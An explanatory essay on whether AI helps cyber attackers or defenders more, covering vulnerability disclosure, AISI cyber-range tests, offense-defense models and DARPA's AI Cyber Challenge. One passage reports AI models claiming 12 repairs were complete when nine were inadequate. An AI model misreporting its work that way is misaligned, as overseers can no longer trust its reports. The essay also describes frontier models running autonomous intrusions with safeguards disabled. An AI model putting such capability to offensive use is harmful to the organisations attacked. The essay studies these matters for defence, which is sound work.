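# Using AI to secure the infrastructure that AI threatens

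## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help intruders break into computers, and it can also help the people who maintain the software fix those flaws. AI has similarly opposed uses in biology, where it can help someone design a dangerous pathogen or help a laboratory detect one, and in public debate, where it can write false news stories or help people recognise them. Much of the published evidence on these uses comes from software, which now runs water works, power grids, hospitals and banks.

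A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another person's files or take over a machine. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Several steps lie between the creation of a flaw and its removal from the last computer. Different people carry out these steps, and attackers have an opportunity to attack at most of them.

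### The life of a flaw

In a hypothetical example, a programmer writes a small library for opening image files and forgets to check that a file's stated size matches its real one. The library is open-source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code, and over the years the developers of a web browser, a messaging app and a hospital's scan viewer add it to their products. Ordinary images cause no trouble, but an attacker could design one that exploits the missing check to take control of the computer that opens it.

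A mistake may remain in software for a decade. An attacker who finds it during that time has a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before a patch exists. Users can do little about it short of removing the software.

A software flaw may be found by the programmer, a company's security team or an independent researcher. Finding flaws used to take scarce expertise, and that scarcity protected a lot of bad code. AI has weakened that protection. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while a group that shared information found 266.

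A finding still needs triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and how soon someone must fix it. Many suspicious lines of code turn out to be harmless because no outsider can reach them. The finder ought to do this work before reporting anything, and then the maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who looks after an open-source project, has to do it again. Sending a careless report takes almost no effort, but the maintainer may spend an evening checking it, so a tool that produces hundreds of plausible reports can overwhelm a small project. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company sends it, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Attackers can try a suspected flaw without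 waiting for anyone to review it, and if it turns out to be nothing, they lose only the time they spent trying it.

People who find flaws normally follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainer privately and publish details only after an agreed time, usually 90 days. The secrecy keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before a patch exists, and the deadline exists because some vendors would otherwise ignore the report. Neither helps if an attacker independently finds the same flaw during those 90 days, which becomes more likely as the tools for finding flaws spread.

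Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for disclosing software flaws. Flaws it reports before 1 January 2027 keep the 90-day limit. For those reported later, the company aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released, whichever comes first. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. If a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Shorter limits make sense if other people with similar models are about to find the same flaw, but they also give volunteer maintainers only a third of the previous time to fix the most serious ones.

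The maintainer now writes the patch, which must remove the flaw without breaking anything else for either the browser or the hospital. Anthropic includes a suggested patch when its tools produce one, but someone who knows the project must still judge it. The flaw usually also gets a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in the international public list of vulnerabilities, so that everyone who uses the library can tell which problem the patch fixes. The volume of this work has grown fast. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,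 warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Announcing a patch alerts attackers as well as users. The corrected code is public, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix. Maintainers cannot avoid this, but whoever found the flaw can delay publishing other details. Anthropic, for example, generally waits 30 days after a patch is released before it publishes full technical details.

The last step is installing the patch, which the maintainer cannot control. A browser may update itself overnight, but a hospital's scan viewer has to wait until its manufacturer builds a new version, and then until the staff can spare the machine. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap, and an exploit remains useful to attackers for as long as the gap lasts.

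Some evidence suggests that attackers with AI do well at this late stage. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates with no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the weaknesses that the attackers used was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). "Weaknesses" may include careless settings as well as software flaws, but the finding still suggests that much of the damage comes from problems that somebody already knew how to fix.

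### Where repair and attack part

Repairing a flaw and exploiting it begin with the same work. Someone reads the code or probes the running program, guesses where one of the programmer's assumptions fails, and builds a test to check the guess. A test that crashes the program proves to a defender that the report deserves attention, and gives an attacker an early version of an exploit. Up to that point the two jobs can look identical, which makes it hard for an AI developer to offer a model that helps with one and refuses the other.

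The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using several frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real mistakes.

After finding a crash, an attacker has to turn it into dependable control of the machine, often by combining several flaws, and has to reach a target that still runs the faulty version. One success may be enough for the attacker, while the defender has to deal with every serious flaw, without breaking anything, on machines that mostly belong to other people. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Part of the reason is that an intruder loses little if their AI agent takes down a hospital network, while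 the hospital would lose a lot if its own agent did so.

A model that is good at finding flaws is not necessarily good at exploiting them. Johnson reports that the security company XBOW tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and judged it exceptional at reasoning about source code but less effective at exploiting what it found. Skill with source code may favor defenders, who have the code of their own products when outsiders often do not. But XBOW also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better without source code than the older GPT-5 had done with it. Interacting with the running system helped the models most, and an attacker can do that whenever the system is on the internet. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, against 40% for GPT-5.

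### What frontier models can do in cyber tests

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short puzzles, each on a single skill. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025; a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Real intrusions require many skills in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from beginning to end without human help.

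AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

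Within weeks a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI reports these figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where it also estimates how fast models are improving. It measures the length of puzzle, in human working time, that a model solves 80% of the time under a fixed limit on computing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. It is uncertain by how much, because only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of those, so the test had too few hard puzzles to measure their limits.

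The institute responded with harder ranges. It spent five months on one, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the models to find, and its security controls were stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that neither of these OpenAI models failed in any run that finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

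*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that a solution had been expected in 2027, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026).

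It is harder to say how far these results apply to a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. It was small, it used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on, and its software lacked the patches of September 2026 and later. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The institute nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve the models' performance.

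A second evaluator, the testing company Irregular, saw a similar jump on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 140 left unsolved are a useful corrective to the perfect score on Zero Energy.

Safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in July 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. This lag is the time defenders have to prepare. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the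 open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. If the lag held, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results cannot predict whether they will make as large a jump as Mythos Preview did.

### What to ask of a defensive use

These tests measure how well AI models can attack systems. Whether the same models make anyone safer depends on which steps they make easier, from finding a flaw to installing its patch. AI usually makes it easier to find flaws, sometimes to write patches, and seldom to install them. If finding flaws becomes easier but no more people are available to fix them, the list of known, unfixed flaws grows.

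Whether the remaining steps get done therefore depends on who is responsible for them and whether they have the time, money and authority. A large software company can assign engineers to a thousand reports and push the patches to its customers. The volunteer who maintains the image library can do neither, and a water utility may not be able to patch its own equipment.

Some defensive programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, work by giving defenders a strong model before attackers have a comparable one. Their value depends on which defenders get access and how long attackers take to catch up.

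The number of suspected flaws is the easiest figure to produce, but it is the weakest evidence of improved security. The number of confirmed flaws is better evidence, and the number of released patches is better still. Users become safer when they install those patches, but developers can rarely say how many users have done so.

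## Whether attack or defense gains more as AI improves

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both get a better tool, such as one that finds software flaws twice as fast, the balance between them can still shift, often toward attackers first and defenders later. The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending. Earlier scholars had often treated the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needed $3 million to beat a defender who had spent $1 million, the attacker would need $6 million to beat one who had spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens if the ratio changes as both sides spend more.

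### Gaps first, saturation later

A wall along half of a border does little good because invaders can go around it, so the second half is worth far more to the defender than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the border with Belgium, a gap that Germany exploited in 1940. They think the defense would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

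When attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws, they mostly find different ones at first, so attackers hold flaws that defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this stage "gap exploitation." As the search continues, defenders find nearly all the flaws and have already fixed most of those that attackers find, a stage called "defensive saturation."

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of one another. Attackers find 100p flaws on average, and defenders miss a share 1−p of these, which leaves attackers with about 100p(1−p) unfixed flaws. That is 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9. A tool that raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides nearly triples the number of unfixed flaws attackers know about, and a further improvement of the same size reverses the increase.

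Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula gives the same result when both sides make equal efforts. They assume that the flaws one side finds are uncorrelated with those the other finds, that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. They also implicitly assume that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it.

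The shift toward defense does not happen in every kind of conflict. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missiles fired at a warship, more missiles on both sides help the attacker, because every interceptor has some chance of missing and the ship probably cannot launch enough of them to make up for the misses. Defenders have better prospects in software because a program has a finite number of flaws, and in principle they could find them all.

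### What happens when the assumptions fail

Attackers and defenders seldom have equal tools. If attackers find a share a of N flaws and defenders independently find a share d, attackers are left with N·a·(1−d) flaws that defenders have missed. With 100 flaws, attackers are left with one if they find 10% and defenders find 90%, but with 81 if those shares are reversed. Differential access, the policy of giving defenders a capability before everyone else, relies on this difference. Equal tools may also be better for defenders than this formula suggests, because two groups that run the same model may find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favors defenders when the two sides' discoveries overlap, which is partly why they called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

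The number of exploitable flaws can also grow, even in a program that nobody edits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, advises exploit developers to keep going back to flaws they once judged unusable, because these may become exploitable later. A stronger model may also recognise mistakes that no earlier tool could detect, so defenders who thought they had found nearly every flaw may have found only most of those the old tools could detect. If the number of flaws within reach grows from 100 to 400 and p is 0.5, the number attackers hold rises from 25 to 100.

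The assumption of instant patching does the most work. Suppose that defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, and that attackers can use any flaw that defenders have either missed or left unfixed. The illustration then gives very different numbers:

| Chance p of finding a given flaw, for each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
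| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

In general, attackers can use N·p·(1−r·p) flaws, where r is the share of found flaws that defenders fix. If r is one half or less, this number rises until p reaches 1, so better tools always help attackers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli and Errico, 2026) argues that AI makes it easier for defenders of open-source software to find flaws and write reports, but that maintainers' capacity to triage reports and release fixes does not automatically grow with the number of reports. This is a reason to expect a low r in open-source software.

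Delay may do more harm than these numbers reflect if attackers attract other attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each flaw as waiting first for a defender to discover it and then in a queue for a patch, while the number of attackers working on it grows. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate. Spare patching capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. If either rate is too low, the few flaws that wait unusually long attract so many attackers that the average is infinite.

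Multiplying both sides' abilities by the same factor can therefore make a safe system unsafe. In Cosandal and colleagues' numerical example, patching kept up with the attackers and discovery did not. This can happen, for example, because the attackers' growth rate is the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If those rates are 3 and 2, doubling only the first raises growth from 1 to 4. Defenders with a fixed budget do best in this model when discovery and spare patching capacity are equal, so buying a better flaw-finder without hiring anyone to write patches is a poor use of money. The unlimited average depends on attackers' interest growing without end, but Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which interest fades.

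Programmers also keep adding flaws. If they add 20 a year and defenders remove half of all existing flaws each year, the total settles at 40. If defenders remove nine-tenths, it settles at about 22, and no amount of searching after release can bring it below the 20 added most recently. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of pressure on the people who repair software. A better tool first causes a temporary surge by finding flaws that have accumulated over years. New code also produces a continuing flow of findings, and the backlog grows as long as real findings arrive faster than people can fix them. A maintainer who is overwhelmed in the first year of AI searching may thus cope well in the third if they can keep up with the steady flow.

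AI could increase or reduce that flow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend" but thinks it may also help people design products with fewer flaws.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Long before AI could find flaws, security researchers disagreed about whether fixing them one at a time did any good. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that it depends on how many flaws there are. If they are sparse, each fix meaningfully reduces what attackers could use, even if a foreign government already knows about that flaw. If they are plentiful, as they seemed to Schneier, attackers who lose one can find another. Eric Rescorla had been more pessimistic in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, arguing that attackers are unlikely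 to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defenders' searches hardly reduce the attackers' supply. Rescorla's conclusion holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model at low levels of effort, but not at high ones.

One way to investigate this is to count how often two parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart obtained a private group of exploit developers' records on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% for a 90-day period and 40% for the whole 14 years. The average exploit remained usable for 6.9 years after the group found the flaw.

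Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, on a US government process for deciding which flaws to keep secret, cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. The overlap figures also count only the cases in which a flaw became public, so they would miss a rival who found one of the group's flaws and kept it secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, that people had reported to software makers. At least two parties had independently reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, though the OpenSSL rate is based on only 57 flaws. These figures come from the October 2017 revision. The July version gave 15% to 20%, which Naked Security, a security news site, reported at the time.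 Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after discovering that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates.

Even the revised count probably misses some duplicates, because few people report a flaw once a patch is out. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so Heartbleed does not count as a duplicate in the data.

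In the illustration, the share of one group's flaws that a second group also finds equals the second group's p. So in both studies, p for software in 2017 was far below the peak at 0.5, in the range where better tools help attackers. This is a rough reading. Some flaws are easier to find and so turn up more than once, so the true p may have been even lower. The studies also measured human researchers using the tools of their day.

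Ablon and Bogart point out that a low overlap could mean either that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find. The difference matters more now than when they wrote. If flaws are few but hard to find, a model that makes them easy to find could let defenders remove most of them. If flaws are dense, defenders have to fix thousands before attackers have trouble finding more, and the number of people available to fix them matters more than the quality of the search.

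### Advantages that attackers claim

The oldest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. In the illustration, with 100 flaws and both sides at p = 0.9, attackers have nine usable flaws on average, and the chance that they have none is below one in 10,000. At p = 0.99 that chance is still only 37%, so a defender can be well past the peak and still not be safe.

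But one flaw seldom gives an intruder everything. AISI's simulated company attack has 32 steps, and a defender can stop it by blocking any step the intruder cannot avoid. Ablon and Bogart advise defenders to assume that someone will get in and to design systems that contain the damage. It is less clear how much containment can achieve without faster repair. Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. Higher scores meant that more of the important systems were compromised. Doubling repair capacity gave a score of 0.657, weakening the links between systems by 60% gave 0.828, and doing both gave 0.623. Faghani suggests in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but these scores are for such a network, and faster repair worked better.

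Attackers also don't have to keep anything running, so they can let an AI agent fail repeatedly, which a hospital cannot risk. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a contest that tested this. AI agents attacked and defended live machines and earned points for keeping their services running. When a defense counted only if the services stayed up, the difference between the agents' success at defending and at breaking in was not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large advantage for attackers in this setting, but it does not prove that the sides were equal. The contest also differed from a hospital in that an outage could not harm patients.

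The remaining argument is that users install patches slowly. Cosandal and colleagues cite a reported 2026 campaign that exploited recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, took control of the first victim's machine in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Software makers can reduce the delay by updating customers' copies automatically, or by running the software on their own servers and patching it there. Neither approach helps the owners of old machines that a technician must visit to patch.

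### Advantages that defenders claim

A company can give an AI model the source code of its products, which outsiders often lack. This advantage does not exist for open-source software, and XBOW's results suggest that it is shrinking for closed-source software. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, older research is inconclusive on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more.

Developers also see new code before anyone else. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, releases a test version every night, and Herr and colleagues note that many of the browser's flaws turn up there and get fixed at once, before they reach most users. If AI made such checks thorough and cheap, developers would release fewer new flaws, which searching after release cannot achieve. However, checking new code does not help with code that people installed ten years ago, and attackers can examine the same release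 a year later with a better model, which may find flaws the developers' model missed.

Defenders' most important advantage is that a correct patch permanently removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. An attacker who finds a flaw has to hope that nobody else does. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which depends on this advantage, a flaw that both sides have found is worth nothing to the attacker. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well AI models can write such patches.

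Three models each tried to attack and to repair the same 209 publicly known flaws, all mistakes in how programs handle memory. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, though that difference may be due to chance. Successful attacks rose by 40 from the older OpenAI model to the newer one, while successful repairs rose by three. An attack counted as soon as it produced observable signs of the flaw, which can be far easier than taking over a machine, so the comparison may overstate the models' ability to attack. In five private test environments without published solutions, repair scored higher in two and attack in three.

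A repair that passes its first test may also fail later. Heldt and colleagues found that in 92 of 524 intervals between changes to the software (18%), another exploit worked after the original one had stopped working, although in some of these intervals the defending model had not finished its repair. The defending model won two of 117 rounds in which it changed the code and an attacking model could then read the patch. The attacker also won if the repair broke the program, so many of those losses may have come from faulty repairs that a competent maintainer would have rejected. The models also misjudged their own work, reporting 12 repairs in the private environments as complete when nine of them were inadequate.

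Defenders can respond by attacking their own patches before release, using the same models attackers would use. This takes extra time and computing power, and some of the work falls on the maintainers who are already the bottleneck.

### What would count as evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question, and much of the data people cite about it could support either side. For example, a record number of patches may mean that defenders are reducing the number of flaws left to fix, or that there are far more flaws than anyone thought.

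Repeated searches would provide more evidence. Suppose defenders search a program, fix what they find, and search again a year later with a stronger model. If the second search finds few serious flaws, even though developers have kept changing the code, defenders are approaching saturation. If each new model finds as many serious flaws as the last, attackers who get that model will find them too, and the early stage continues.

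Researchers could also repeat the rediscovery studies with AI by having two teams search the same code separately and counting the flaws that both find. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of Claude's findings are another source of data on overlap. A much higher overlap than in 2017 would favor defenders where patches follow quickly, but where patches take months, attackers would already know many of the flaws that are still unpatched.

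Actual attacks are the hardest evidence to interpret. If attackers with AI keep using old flaws, as the NCSC observed in November 2026, new flaws may have become scarce, or the old ones may still work well enough that attackers don't need new ones. Also measuring the patch gap would help distinguish these explanations. Defenders are gaining if users install patches faster and successful attacks fall, but attackers are gaining if the backlog of confirmed flaws grows and they exploit more of those flaws before users install the fixes, however many flaws defenders have found.

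## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws themselves, so they could count how many the systems missed, which is impossible with ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

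Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. The top three in the August 2025 final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The finalists mostly used models released in 2025 or earlier, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. These are much weaker than the models AISI tested in 2026.

### The task and the scoring

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems, and several of them had competed in the contest or helped to run it. The final lasted about 143 hours, and the teams could not touch their systems once it began. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for language models.

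The organisers inserted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, into copies of real open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most imitated past flaws, but the organisers wrote them from scratch so that no model could have memorised the answer. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some challenges and six hours to review a recent code change in others.

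A system could earn points in four ways. A proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave in a detectable way, earned up to 2 points. A patch earned up to 6 points. Correctly judging whether another tool's warning was real earned up to 1 point. A system could also link the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if every link was right and losing as many if any was wrong. The weights reflect how much of a developer's time each submission saves or wastes.

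The value of proofs, patches and judgements fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch earned 6 points if submitted immediately, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the end. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%. The rule was lenient to encourage experiments, but a maintainer who received one bad patch for every good one would probably judge that error rate more harshly.

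A patch also had to stop every proof that any team or the organisers held for that flaw, including proofs the patch's author had never seen. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers checked patches by hand after the contest, because a patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests without fixing the flaw.

### How a system divides the work

All the finalists' systems followed roughly the same steps. The system first searches for suspicious behaviour, often by fuzzing, which is running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It can also use static analysis, which examines the code without running it, or use a language model to read the code. Next it tries to confirm the flaw by producing a proof. A language model then uses the crash report and the surrounding code to write a patch. The system rebuilds the program with the patch, runs the proof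 again to check that the crash has gone, and usually runs the project's own tests to see whether anything else has broken. If any of these checks fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

One bug can cause hundreds of different crashes, so the system must also work out which crashes share a cause. Four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every crash they had found.

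The teams relied on language models to different degrees. The winner, Team Atlanta, drew its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes a system that combines language models with fuzzing, static analysis and symbolic execution, a technique that works out mathematically which inputs will reach a given line of code. The models wrote small programs to generate inputs in formats that a fuzzer would be unlikely to produce by chance, and the fuzzers then tested many variations. Team Atlanta ran three separate search systems that shared as little as possible, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. It also used several patching agents with different designs because it expected some to succeed where others failed.

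The security company Theori, which finished third, relied mostly on models and kept fuzzing as a backup. Theori (2025) says it kept costs down by screening reports of possible flaws in two steps. An ordinary static analyser produced long lists of reports, about 99.9% of them false alarms, and language models reading the code added more. A model first gave each report a quick score, for about a tenth of a cent. Only the top fifth went to an agent that browsed the code and decided whether the flaw was real, for about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost about $10 and the agent's checks about $1,000, compared with $5,000 for the agent to check them all. For each report that survived, one group of agents tried to build a proof of the flaw while another agent wrote a patch. Once there was a proof, the system tested the patch against it and started again if the patch failed.

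Theori wrote that no other team had chosen to have models write proofs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found agents that did this in five of the seven systems. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by the company that came second, estimated that the fourth-placed team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, produced about 90% of its proofs that way.

Unlike Team Atlanta, Theori submitted patches for flaws it had not proved, up to two for each patch with a proof. Team Atlanta could have done the same but chose not to. By Team Atlanta's account, three of Theori's unproven patches were correct, which is impressive given that the system had no observed failure to work from. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, against 91% of Team Atlanta's. The penalty for inaccuracy lowered Theori's score by about 16 points, and it missed second place, and another $1.5 million, by 8.7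 points.

This does not show which design was better. Theori scored highest for proofs in Java and earned the most points per dollar. It spent about $32,000, compared with Team Atlanta's $103,000. Its system nearly stopped scoring after the fourth of seven phases, probably for reasons that had little to do with language models.

### The results, and why the percentages differ

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
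|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found, as first announced | 1 | 18 |

In the final, the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Many reports, including one by Axios, give lower rates of 77% and 61%. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, showed those figures on stage in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They were based on a count of 70 planted flaws, which the organisers later corrected to 63. A correction at the foot of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains the change.

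That announcement has two mistakes of its own. It refers once to "63 challenges", but the final had 53 challenges and 63 planted flaws. It also gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched, but they patched 43 of 54, or 80%.

Carney's slides define the figure of about $152 per task as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of links, so it is not the price of a patch. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 on computing and models, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The second figure overstates the cost per flaw of running a single system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or the time a maintainer would need to review the result.

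Much besides the systems changed between the semifinal and the final. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite, and Carney recalled in an interview with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that teams then had only a few hundred dollars of computing. A team could get credit for a patch only if its own system had first proved the flaw. The organisers dropped this rule for the final because it held back systems that were good at repair but poor at searching. The models in the final were also a year newer. The rise from 37% to 86% is real progress in what such systems could do with the money and models available, but it does not measure how much any one technique improved.

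### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled test programs, and they think it probably crashed the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which had been competitive until then. The main scheduling machine of the last-placed team, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second for proofs but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code.

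The winner had its own troubles. Its system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. Hours before the deadline, the team also found that a rule telling the system not to patch test code would skip any file with "fuzz" in its path, and the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects. (The projects in the final turned out not to have the prefix.)

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find and fix. They fuzzed the same programs without a language model, under good laboratory conditions, and found 34 of the 63 flaws. They also gave the proofs to two simple patching agents, one of them Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and between them the agents correctly repaired 36. A system that used only these basic methods and didn't break down would have finished in the top three.

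The language models still made a clear difference. Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow elaborate rules before the program will process them. The finalists found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that gave the system a recent code change, so a model could analyze the new code for possible flaws. This suggests the models of 2025 were most useful for checking new code before release, when flaws are easiest to fix.

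### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

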